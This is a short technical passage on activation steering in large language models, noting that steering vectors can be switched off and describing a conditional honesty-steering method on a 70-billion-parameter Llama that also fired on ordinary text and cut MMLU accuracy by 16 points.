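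A steering vector can be switched off when it isn't needed, unlike a change to the weights. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as an advantage of steering over fine-tuning for logical reasoning. A loss on history questions may not matter if the vector is active only during mathematics, but then the rule for activating it also needs testing. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only when its activations fell below a threshold for honesty. Activations on ordinary text also fell below that threshold, so the method steered harmless questions too, and accuracy on MMLU dropped by 16 points.
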